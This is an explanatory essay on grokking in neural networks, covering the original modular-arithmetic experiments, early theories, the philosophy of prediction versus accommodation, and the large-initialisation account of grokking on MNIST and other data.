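# Grokking phenomena that theory predicted before they were observed

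## Grokking and what was known about it when the predictions were made

Grokking is generalisation to unseen data long after a neural network has fitted its training data. Early in training, the network answers every training example correctly but does little better than guess on examples held back from training. It can stay in that state for tens or hundreds of thousands more training steps. Then, with no change to the data or the procedure, it starts to get the unseen examples right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, using a word that Robert Heinlein coined in a science-fiction novel.

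Researchers have since offered many explanations for grokking. Most account for results their proposers already knew about, but a few led to predictions of new behaviour: grokking on data where it had not been the norm, grokking as networks get larger, and grokking in reverse. How much credit these predictions deserve depends heavily on what people already knew in mid-2022.

### Accuracy, overfitting and the size of the weights

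A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its weights or parameters. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network gets right. Test accuracy is the same share for examples not used in training (Power and colleagues write "validation accuracy"). A network with high training accuracy and poor test accuracy has overfitted, meaning it has learned the examples without learning the rule behind them. In grokking, further training greatly improves an overfitted network's test accuracy, whereas the textbook remedy for overfitting is to stop training early, on the assumption that continuing will not help.

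Three other quantities appear in nearly every theory of grokking. The first is the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the parameters. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has a weight norm of 5.

Weight decay is a training penalty that steadily shrinks the parameters. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, write the penalised objective in the usual way, as

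L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where L is the ordinary loss, θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ is their norm and λ sets the strength of the decay. Under plain gradient descent the penalty subtracts ηλθ from the weights at every step, where η is the learning rate, or step size. A weight therefore keeps its size only as long as the training data keep pushing it back up. Most of Power and colleagues' runs used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so decay on its own took a thousandth off every weight at each step, and would have halved an unused weight in about 700 steps.

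The last quantity is the initialisation scale. Software libraries have a standard recipe for drawing a network's random starting weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, multiply all of these weights by a single factor α, so α = 1 is the standard initialisation and α = 2 doubles the weight norm while keeping the same pattern of weights.

### The original experiment

Power and colleagues, working at OpenAI, presented their finding at a workshop in 2021 and posted the paper in January 2022. Xu and colleagues credit Blanc and others with noticing late generalisation earlier, in 2020 work on matrix sensing (recovering a matrix from partial measurements) and simplified shallow networks. But the 2022 paper made the effect famous because it was so extreme there.

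The tasks were small tables of arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With modulus 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. An experimenter can list all 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, train a network on a random portion and test it on the rest. Many later studies use modulus 113. Power and colleagues used 97, which gives 9,409 pairs for addition, and they also tried subtraction, division, several polynomials and the composition of permutations of five objects.

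The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that 17 comes after 16, or that the symbols are numbers at all, so the network has to infer the structure from how the symbols combine. The task resembles filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. A network that has only memorised its portion of the table has no basis for filling in the rest, and a random guess is right about once in 97 tries.

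The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. In the best-known run, it learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely changed until 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000.

That run used no weight decay. Power and colleagues left it out on purpose, to show how late generalisation can begin. In many later theories, weight decay drives grokking, so those theories need another mechanism to explain this run, which is the most famous example of grokking.

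They also tested how well the network could memorise. They gave some of the training examples wrong answers, drawn at random from other examples, and the network still reached 100% training accuracy in every case. With up to 1,000 of these wrong answers, it generalised nearly as well as it had without them. The network could evidently have memorised the whole training set, which leaves open why it generalised at all.

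### What was known by mid-2022

Power and colleagues compared interventions on the permutation task under a fixed budget of 100,000 steps, and found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the others. Decay towards zero worked better than decay towards the starting weights. In May 2022, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Grokking* that weight decay also made a transformer learning addition modulo 53 generalise sooner. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut the generalisation time to below 1,000 steps and eliminated the delay. So it was already known that ordinary regularisation (any measure that restrains overfitting) could remove grokking altogether. Manir and Rupa (2026) later reported in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* that grokking occurs only within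 a narrow range of weight decay, and that too much or too little prevents generalisation.

Networks take longer to generalise when they have less training data. For the permutation task, with between 25% and 30% of the table in the training set, Power and colleagues found that removing one percentage point of data added 40 to 50% to the median time to generalise. Compounded over those five points, the increase makes that time between five and eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Grokking was typical when the training set was not much larger than the minimum needed to generalise.

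Grokking does not happen below some amount of training data. Power and colleagues showed this only within a fixed budget of training steps, so their networks might have needed longer. For one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the budget even when trained on 95% of the operation table. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues gave a reason to expect a threshold that longer training would not remove, and a way to calculate where it lies.

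Their argument uses a toy network that adds two numbers from 0 to 9. There are 55 problems, counting a + b and b + a as one. For each number, the network learns a list of coordinates called an embedding. To answer a + b, it adds the embeddings of a and b and passes the sum to a second component, the decoder, which outputs the answer. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. The decoder has learned to output 14 when it receives the sum of the embeddings of 6 and 8. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum, the decoder receives the same input and outputs 14 for the unseen problem too.

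Liu, Kitouni and colleagues assume an ideal network, one that fits the training data perfectly and whose decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. If two training problems have the same answer, the embeddings of the numbers in each problem must then add up to the same point. Each such pair of problems therefore gives one linear equation that the embeddings must satisfy. With enough equations, the only possible arrangement, apart from shifting and stretching, places the ten numbers evenly along a line, and the network gets every unseen sum right. With too few, disorderly arrangements fit the training set equally well.

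On this account, the critical training-set size is the smallest amount of data that determines the arrangement. For the toy task, the calculation put the threshold at about 40% of the problems, or 22 of the 55. When Liu, Kitouni and colleagues trained real networks, the number of steps needed to reach an orderly arrangement rose sharply at about the same fraction. In a similar experiment with permutations of three objects, the jump came at about 50%. Power and colleagues' curves had already given reason to expect a threshold, so predicting its location was more impressive than predicting its existence. However, the setting was very simple, with addition built into the network.

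Later measurements fit the general picture. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark put the threshold for a transformer on addition modulo 113 at about a quarter of the table, or some 3,200 pairs. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), networks that learned modular addition from 1,000 or 1,500 examples did not reach even 50% test accuracy, while the time they took to memorise was almost the same at every size. (The term "critical dataset size" belongs to a later theory, circuit efficiency, which derives it from a comparison between two mechanisms inside the network.)

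Studies from 2019 and 2020, which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark cite, had also shown that networks with large initial weights fit their training data easily but generalise poorly. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had found that smaller initial embeddings worked better in their toy network. Both findings are consistent with a later prediction, though neither showed how to produce grokking on demand.

Researchers had studied grokking much less on natural data, such as images. Power and colleagues said that effects like grokking were far weaker in such data, and they ran all their own experiments on arithmetic and algebra. The May 2022 version of *Towards Understanding Grokking* had no experiments on images either.

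### The early explanations

Researchers had proposed four explanations of grokking by the summer of 2022. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues attributed it to slow representation learning. In their account, the decoder memorises quickly, but the network generalises only once the embeddings have formed an orderly arrangement.

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, pointed to an instability in Adam and similar optimisers, the standard methods for choosing the size of each training step. Late in training, the norm of the last layer's weights grows rapidly, the loss spikes and the norm levels off, and then the cycle repeats. They called these cycles slingshots, and found that in runs without weight decay, grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of one. They also made a small prediction. If the instability arises when the optimiser divides by very small numbers,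 raising ε, a constant that keeps the divisor away from zero, should remove it. It did, and the network with the largest ε had not generalised after 500,000 steps. This is good evidence about training without weight decay, which also produced the original grokking curve, but weaker evidence about grokking in general.

Millidge (2022), in *Grokking Grokking*, described training after the network has fit its data as a random walk among the many weight settings with zero training loss. The walk continues until it reaches a region where the network generalises. Weight decay would shorten the walk if such regions lie near zero in weight space.

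In *Building agents that know how to experiment*, an issue of his newsletter on AI alignment, Shah (2021) guessed that the general solution is simpler than the memorised one, so training can push it to higher confidence, say 0.99 on the right answer against 0.95, and the network keeps it once found. He saw a problem with this idea, because it implied that larger networks should favour memorising, and he expected the opposite. Shah later helped develop the circuit-efficiency theory, which includes a much more precise version of this idea.

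All four were informal, or worked out only for toy cases. According to Xu and colleagues, nobody had proved from start to finish that a model would fit early, generalise badly for a long time and then generalise well until they did so themselves in 2026, for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. "Theory" in the 2022 and 2023 papers usually means a proposed mechanism backed by a simplified calculation. Such a theory can still stick its neck out, and between late 2022 and late 2023 several did:

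- **October 2022.** Liu, Michaud and Tegmark: networks that start from unusually large weights should grok on ordinary data, including images of handwritten digits, and the delay should vary inversely with weight decay.
- **January 2023.** Nanda and colleagues: other small tasks should show grokking too, if grokking is a phase change that limited data and regularisation bring into view.
- **March 2023.** Davies, Langosco and Krueger: delayed generalisation should also appear as model size increases, rather than as training goes on (model-wise grokking).
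- **September 2023.** Varma and colleagues: a network that has grokked should fall back to poor test accuracy when training continues on a small enough subset of its data (ungrokking), and near a particular dataset size delayed generalisation should reach only middling accuracy (semi-grokking).
- **November 2023.** Lyu and colleagues: with suitably chosen data, a network should generalise first and lose its test accuracy late in training (misgrokking).

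## When a prediction supports a theory more than an explanation after the fact

Every item on that list sounds more impressive because a theory predicted it. Philosophers of science have long debated whether prediction should make a difference. Predictivism is the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it, that is, explained a result the theorist already knew.

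In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Eric Barnes traces the dispute to disagreement over theories of unobservable things. Critics complained that a theorist could always adjust such a theory to fit any amount of data. William Whewell answered that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes suggested that predictions seem special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for believing it. He thought the extra support came entirely from that reason, so a pure guess would be no better supported for having been made first.

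Karl Popper wrote that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning that people who did not hold the theory would have expected something else. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives the usual modern definition of a risky prediction as one that would probably fail if the theory were false.

### Temporal novelty and use novelty

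Popper also thought of a prediction as coming before the observation. A predicted result has temporal novelty if nobody had observed it when the theorist made the prediction. This criterion is easy to understand and often easy to check, but it gives the wrong answer in the famous case of Mercury's orbit. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts a little with each orbit, and Newton's theory gets the size of the shift wrong. Astronomers knew this long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. The shift therefore has no temporal novelty, yet most philosophers think it strongly supports general relativity. According to *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006), Mercury's orbit played no part in the construction of the theory.

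Elie Zahar used this example in 1973 to argue for a different test. John Worrall later condensed it into the rule, quoted by Carrier (1988) in *On Novel Facts*, that "one can't use the same fact twice", once to build a theory and again to support it. Under this test, a result has use novelty if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if it was already known. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, considers this clearly the better test, since any benefit of prediction should remain if the data already existed but were unread.

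Use novelty is much harder to establish, because it depends on what the theorist was thinking. Alan Musgrave objected that two scientists could reach the same theory by different routes, and the same evidence would then support it for one but not the other. Carrier adds that historians often cannot reconstruct even one route. They have variously traced Lavoisier's theory of combustion to the disappearance of heated diamonds, the fizzing of gases out of solids, the nature of acids, the weight that metals gain when heated, and a general theory of gases. The gas released when metal compounds turn back into metal can support his theory if he started from the weight of metals, but not if he started from fizzing.

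Worrall's solution is to ask which data the theory needed, rather than which data its inventor happened to use. Many theories have a general core plus some adjustable values. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine that light through two slits, measure the pattern of bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength. The bands then support that wavelength if light is a wave, but they give no reason to think that light is a wave. A correct prediction about a different experiment, made using that wavelength, does support the wave theory itself.

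Suppose a theory of grokking has a constant for how quickly the delay before generalization grows as training data shrink, and the theorist sets it using the 40 to 50% increase that Power and colleagues measured for each percentage point of data removed. Matching that measurement then can't count as a success for the theory, but correctly predicting the delay on a second task without changing the constant could.

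### Why a successful prediction might count for more

Defenders of weak predictivism think a successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue in the theory, but they disagree about which virtue. Their position is now more popular than the view that prediction is better in itself, which few philosophers hold.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, worry that theorists overfit their data, much as neural networks do. Real measurements contain errors, so a theory that matches them too closely has probably captured some of the errors along with the pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data, Annie, who sees all of it before proposing her theory, and Penny, who builds hers from the first part and then predicts the rest accurately. Penny's accurate predictions are evidence, which Annie lacks, that she did not overfit the data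 she used to build her theory.

They do not conclude that Penny's theory is always the better bet. For some statistical models there is a direct way to check for overfitting, known as the Akaike information criterion:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so a model with ten of them must fit better than a model with three by more than 7 units to score higher. If a reader can compute this score for both theories, it no longer matters whether the theorists had seen the results before proposing them. That history is useful when the reader can't compute the score, which is usually the case with theories of grokking because nobody can say exactly how many adjustable parts they have.

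Patrick Maher's coin example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a similar point. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and forecasts heads on the hundredth. Another person calls all 99 tosses in advance and also forecasts heads on the hundredth. Almost everyone would trust the second person more, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so it is far more likely that this person has a method that works. But Marc Lange noticed that the difference nearly vanishes if the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Anyone can see that pattern, so the person who watched first has as good a basis for the next forecast as the person who called the tosses. Lange's variation is a strong argument for the weak view, because the second person still made the calls in advance but lost nearly all of the advantage.

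Deborah Mayo's account rests on severe tests, which a theory would probably fail if it were false. Predictions often, but not always, provide such tests, and some accommodations do too. Her simplest example is a teacher who adds up a class's exam scores and announces the average. The teacher built the claim entirely from the scores, yet it could hardly have fitted them if it were false.

By contrast, one study compared many infant-care practices, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With that many comparisons, some correlations would appear by chance, and a researcher who picked those out afterwards and presented them as findings would not have tested them severely. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) identifies the deep learning equivalent as searching over hyperparameters (settings such as the learning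 rate and the weight decay) until the desired result appears. When a theory predicts a new kind of grokking, one training curve of the right shape is weak evidence if the researchers tried hundreds of settings to get it, and much stronger evidence if the theory specified which setting to use.

Barnes is more interested in what a prediction reveals about the person making it. In *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008), he gives the example of a self-described psychic whose many precise predictions about a stranger's future all come true. In his account, scientists who publicly back a theory before the evidence is in show that they have other reasons for believing it. If the prediction succeeds, those reasons gain credibility along with the theory. The strength of the commitment also matters, because a researcher who says that a network will lose its test accuracy has predicted more than one who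 says it might.

### The case for ignoring history

The opposing view is that confirmation depends only on the logical relation between theory, evidence and background knowledge. Swinburne's *Predictivism* holds that this is normally true, with exceptions only where the background evidence has a special character. The argument is that if Annie and Penny propose the same theory, it cannot be more likely to be true when Penny states it, which is hard to dispute for a reader who knows everything relevant.

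Colin Howson also showed that evidence can support a theory built to fit it. Suppose an urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, and gets 620 black. The hypothesis that about 62% of the tickets are black comes straight from the draws, and the draws support it very well. This example refutes the extreme form of predictivism, which holds that evidence used to build a theory never supports it.

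Howson explains why prediction sometimes does look better. Suppose two general theories each have a probability of 0.2. One implies the result. The other fits it only if an adjustable constant has one particular value out of four equally likely ones. The adjusted version of the second theory starts with a probability of 0.05, because it is a more specific claim. If the result then favours the theory that predicted it, that is because this theory started with a higher probability, not because the prediction came before the result.

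Weak predictivists can accept all of this, but they reply that readers rarely know everything relevant. Readers cannot see how many versions of a theory its inventor discarded, or how much the final one was adjusted to fit the evidence, so knowing whether the theory predicted a result gives them indirect evidence about both. Even Robin Collins, who wrote a paper against the value of prediction, conceded that it can reveal something about a theory's structure. Roger White goes further and argues that scientists do not fully know how reliable their own methods are, so successful predictions would tell them something even if they had all the available evidence. Worrall, by contrast, treats use novelty as a guide to logical relations and, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), explicitly denies that the order of theory and evidence matters.

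An explanation after the fact can occasionally support a theory more than a prediction does. Dellsén points out that data collected before a theory existed are less likely to be fraudulent, since nobody had a reason to fake them in the theory's favour. This matters little for grokking, because the networks are small and other researchers can rerun the experiments.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much a result should change someone's confidence in a theory. Write T for the theory and E for the result:

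P(T | E) = P(E | T) P(T) / [P(E | T) P(T) + P(E | not T) P(not T)]

Suppose a reader gives a theory of grokking a probability of 0.2 before an experiment, and the theory gives the result a probability of 0.9. If the result would have only a 0.1 chance of appearing were the theory false, the reader's new probability is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Now suppose the result was fairly likely anyway, with a probability of 0.6 if the theory is false:

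0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

The theory was equally confident and equally correct both times. In the first case the reader goes from doubting it to thinking it probably true, and in the second the reader barely moves. The risky prediction also costs more if it fails:

| Probability of the result if the theory is false | Reader's probability if the result appears | Reader's probability if it does not |
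|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (risky) | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 (safe) | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The calculation does not include the date when a result was observed. Someone could predict today that a transformer will generalise sooner on some untried arithmetic task if it gets more training data. Nobody has seen that result, so it would have temporal novelty, but after Power and colleagues' experiments almost everyone would expect it. A result from 2022 that no other theory could explain would support a theory far more, provided that the theorist did not simply tailor the theory to it.

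The date does affect how well people can estimate the numbers. Once a result is certain, its probability is 1 whether or not the theory is true, so the formula returns the 0.2 that the reader started with. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Howson and Peter Urbach answer that the reader should use the probabilities they would have assigned if they had not known the result. Worrall calls it "extremely tricky" to make sense of that instruction, and hindsight makes it harder, because known results tend to look as if they had been likely all along. It helps to check the estimates against what other researchers said they expected at the time.

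Flexibility lowers P(E | T). If a theory could accommodate three different outcomes about equally well, none of them can have a probability much above one third under that theory. Lowering P(E | T) from 0.9 to 0.3 in the risky case reduces the theory's final probability from 0.69 to 0.43.

### Why the order of a paper is not the order of discovery

A typical machine-learning paper presents a theory, derives a prediction and then reports an experiment that confirms it. The researchers may have worked in that order. They may also have seen a strange training curve, built a theory to explain it and presented the theory first, or alternated between theory and experiment for months. The finished paper would look much the same in each case. In a 1964 radio talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar complained that a paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind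 the work, though he did not accuse scientists of inventing facts.

One version of the problem is presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the data as if it had come first. Psychologists call this HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as a recurrent trend in deep-learning research, though this is a judgement not based on a count. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that hindsight and confirmation bias can lead researchers to do it without noticing.

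Preregistration is the standard remedy. Researchers state their hypotheses and how they will test them in a timestamped document that they cannot later change without leaving a record. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, distinguishes committing to a theoretical prediction, which makes it possible for the theory to fail, from committing to an analysis plan, which limits false positives. A preregistered grokking study could do both by specifying the task, the training-set size, the weight decay, the number of runs, and the test accuracy that would count as failure.

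Hypotheses are confirmed less often when researchers commit to them in advance. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, for which journals review the plan before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias in Registered Reports, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain much of the gap. The gap therefore doesn't measure HARKing alone, but it shows that a confirmed hypothesis in an ordinary paper may be weak evidence.

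Preregistering a safe prediction would not make it risky. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* also argues that statistical inference can be valid without preregistration. Small networks take so little compute to train that a researcher could run the experiment privately before registering the plan. Tests by other groups after publication avoid this problem, at least when they try something the original researchers had not, because the publication date then shows that the prediction came before the result.

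### Four questions to put to each prediction

1. **Was the result unknown?** This is the question of temporal novelty, and earlier papers can usually answer it. Close relatives of the result count too. Someone who had seen grokking on one arithmetic task had some reason to expect it on another.

2. **Was it left out of the theory's construction?** This is the question of use novelty. The researchers' own account of how they worked is relevant evidence, as is whether they set any of the theory's constants using the same experiments that they then cite in its support.

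3. **Did the theory require the result or only permit it?** The answer fixes P(E | T). One way to find out is to ask whether the researchers would have given up or changed the theory if the experiment had gone the other way. A theory that fits both outcomes has not predicted either.

4. **How likely was the result on rival views?** The answer fixes P(E | not T), and with it the risk. For the predictions made in late 2022, the rivals included slow representation learning, slingshots and a random walk among solutions, along with the plain expectation that known patterns would continue. If those views also led people to expect the result, its appearance does little to single out the theory that predicted it.

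## Grokking on handwritten digits from large initial weights

In October 2022, nearly all known examples of grokking came from small tables of arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed in *Omnigrok* that a network groks because its starting weights are too large for the task. If they were right, enlarging the initial weights should produce grokking on ordinary data. They tried it on film reviews, molecules and images of handwritten digits, and generalisation came late in all three.

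### Training loss as an L, test loss as a U

Their account rests on a quantity called the reduced loss. Fix a weight norm w and, among all the weight settings with that norm, find the one with the lowest training loss. Call it θ*(w). Then

reduced training loss = L_train(θ*(w))

reduced test loss = L_test(θ*(w))

Repeating this for many values of w gives two curves of loss against norm.

A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show their shapes. It receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs ax₁ + bx₂. Suppose the true rule is to add the two numbers, so the correct weights are a = 1 and b = 1. The only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2, and the only test example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 1. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit the training example. The pair with the smallest norm is (1, 1), whose norm is √2, or about 1.41. With squared error as the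 loss, the reduced losses are:

| Weight norm | Reduced training loss | Reduced test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 |

As the weight norm grows, training loss falls to zero and stays there, forming an L-shaped curve. Below a norm of 1.41, the weights are too small to produce the answer 2. Above it, some pair always sums to 2, but the two weights are further apart at larger norms. At a norm of 4, for example, the weights can be about 3.65 and −1.65, which give the right answer on the training example but 3.65 instead of 1 on the test example. Test loss therefore falls and then rises, forming a U-shaped curve.

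Liu, Michaud and Tegmark estimated the curves for real networks by rescaling the weights after every training step to keep their norm fixed. They found the same two shapes, called their explanation the LU mechanism, and named the range of norms at the bottom of the U the Goldilocks zone. *Deep Grokking* (2024) points out that Fort and Scherlis had already described this idea in 2018, as a thick, hollow shell in the space of possible weights where networks tend to generalise well.

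### How a large start delays generalisation

Now suppose the two-weight model starts at (7, 1) and trains by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01. The training example's gradient is the same for both weights, so each falls by about 3 and the difference between them stays at 6. After about a dozen steps the weights are close to (4, −2). The model then fits the training example and outputs 4 on the test example.

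From then on, the training data don't affect the difference between the weights, and weight decay alone shrinks it by a thousandth at each step. The test answer takes about 700 steps to fall from 4 to 2.5, and about 4,100 steps to come within 5% of the correct answer.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark think something similar happens in networks with many thousands of weights. A network that starts far to the right on the U can fit its training data with hardly any change in norm, because training loss is close to zero all along the foot of the L. Weight decay then slowly reduces the norm, and the network generalises when it reaches the bottom of the U. A network that starts too far to the left has a high training loss, so fitting the data increases its norm, and training and test loss fall together.

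All of this assumes that small-norm solutions are the ones that generalise. Suppose the true rule in the two-weight model had been to double x₁ and ignore x₂, which also gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Starting from (7, 1), the weights would pass close to the correct pair, (2, 0), and continue towards (1, 1), so the model would learn the rule and then lose it. The U-shaped curve is evidence that smaller-norm solutions generalise better for handwritten digits, but the theory could not have guaranteed this.

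Some early readers doubted that weight norm was a sensible thing to measure. Marius Hobbhahn posted a summary the day after the paper appeared (Hobbhahn (2022), in *Paper+Summary*), and one commenter called the norm "an extremely unnatural metric for neural networks". The paper's networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights going into a layer of such units and halving all those coming out can change the norm, but it doesn't change the network's outputs. For example, a chain of two weights, 3 and 4, multiplies a positive input by 12 and has a norm of 5. Weights of 6 and 2 also multiply it by 12, but their norm is about 6.3.

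Another commenter replied that the account can hold even if different networks perform equally well at different norms. It is enough that the best network changes with the norm, or that training moves in a different direction. This seems right, but it affects how to read the U.

Rescaling layers can raise the norm without changing the outputs, so any solution that exists at a small norm also exists at every larger one. Good solutions therefore exist at large norms too, and the right arm of the U is high because training doesn't find them.

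### Digits, film reviews and molecules

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training. Networks normally learn it quickly, with no noticeable delay before they generalize. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark first measured the reduced losses on MNIST and found the L-shaped training curve and the U-shaped test curve. They then departed from normal practice by training on only 1,000 of the images and enlarging the initial weights.

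The rest of the set-up was ordinary. The network had three layers, was 200 units wide and used ReLU activations. Training used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay. The network had ten outputs, one for each digit, and the loss was the squared difference between these and a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The network fitted its 1,000 training images quickly, but its accuracy on new images rose much later.

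The same experiment appeared that month in a revised version of *Towards Understanding Grokking*, where Liu, Kitouni and colleagues wrote that they were showing grokking on a mainstream benchmark "for the first time". They varied the weight decay and the learning rate of the last layer. With enough weight decay the delay disappeared, with low weight decay and a low learning rate the network only memorised, and grokking occurred in between. The time to generalise also rose steeply once the training set fell below a certain size, as Power and colleagues had found for arithmetic. However, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues counted a network as having generalised on MNIST if it reached 60% accuracy on unseen images, whereas their toy arithmetic experiments required 90%. Some of the runs they classed as grokking may therefore have ended well short of the near-perfect accuracy in the original result.

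Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones in the IMDb dataset. With initial weights six times their standard size, the network fitted the training reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise at about 1,000. On QM9, a database of small molecules and their properties, initial weights three times their standard size were enough to delay generalisation.

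These effects were weaker than on arithmetic. The film-review network took about ten times as long to start generalising as it had taken to fit its data, compared with more than 100 times as long in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute the difference to representation learning. An arithmetic network can solve almost no unseen sums until it has arranged its symbols in a useful order. Two images of a 7 usually share many dark pixels before any training, so even a badly overfitted network can use that similarity to recognise some new images.

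The account also implies that grokking should not occur with the full datasets, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark did not find it there. With more data, fewer wrong solutions fit the training set. If the two-weight model also had (1, 0) as a training example, only the weights (1, 1) would fit both examples, so fitting the data would correct unequal weights directly, without waiting for weight decay. Ruling out grokking in this case counts in the theory's favour, but this was the safer half of the prediction, because people had trained networks on all of MNIST for decades without reporting long delays, though usually from standard initial weights.

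Grokking on MNIST takes a small dataset and very unusual initial weights, and it is much easier to produce with a loss function that few people would choose for the task. Most people use cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark repeated the experiment with cross-entropy, they needed to multiply the initial weights by 100. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports an experiment with the same scale and only 200 images, and describes grokking in this setting as something that researchers can induce only artificially, with very small training sets.

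### How new the result was

Nobody seems to have reported grokking on MNIST before October 2022, so the result had temporal novelty. Its use novelty is more doubtful, because Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had measured the loss curves on MNIST before they induced grokking there. From these curves, they already knew that a network trained at a large weight norm would fit its training images and do badly on new ones. They still had to predict that ordinary training would bring such a network back to a smaller norm, that it would then generalise, and that this would take a long time.

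They also chose the amount of data and the initialisation scale to produce the effect. The theory implies that the initial weights must be large but does not predict how large, and the scales that worked ranged from 3 for molecules to 100 for digits with cross-entropy. If a scale of 3 had failed on MNIST, they could have tried 6 or 9 without contradicting the theory. Strong evidence against it would have required a network that started at a large norm, drifted down into the Goldilocks zone and still failed on new images.

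Earlier research had made part of the result likely. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues say they chose large initial weights because the 2019 and 2020 studies by Xu, Zhang and others had linked such weights to poor generalisation. They also cite a 2020 study by Woodworth and others showing that the initialisation scale affects whether a network learns new features of its data or behaves more like a simple model with fixed features. Power and colleagues had also shown that weight decay helps networks generalise on arithmetic. Someone who knew all this could have guessed that a network with oversized weights would do badly on new images at first and improve as weight decay shrank them. The long delay and clear plateau before the improvement would have been harder to guess.

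A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who had run grokking experiments on modular addition, had assumed that training found memorisation first simply because it was easier. The commenter called the importance of the initial norm "a big update for me" and added that nobody seemed to have plotted it against grokking before. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) calls it "a well-known result" that larger initial weights delay grokking, so the prediction probably looks safer now than it did at the time.

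Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) reports grokking on 1,000 MNIST images with a scale of 8. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), the paper that introduced misgrokking, confirms that a larger scale also delays generalisation on modular addition. There is now little doubt that large initial weights can produce a long delay, and most of the disagreement is about why they do so.

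### Other explanations for the delay

One alternative explanation is that the network's outputs start out very large and take a long time to shrink. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, repeated the MNIST experiment in a simpler form. They trained a network to tell 3s from 5s using 1,000 images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, with initial weights six times their standard size and a learning rate a tenth of the original. Generalisation still came late, though the delay looked less extreme because the network also took longer to fit its training data.

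Jeffares and colleagues noticed that the network's outputs started far above 1 in size, although every correct answer was 0 or 1. This happened because multiplying every weight in a three-layer ReLU network by 6 multiplies the output by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, ignoring the small constants that each layer adds. They call this a very poor inductive bias, meaning that the network's built-in tendencies suit the task badly. With standard initial weights, the network took about 100 steps to find a solution that generalised, instead of about 100,000.

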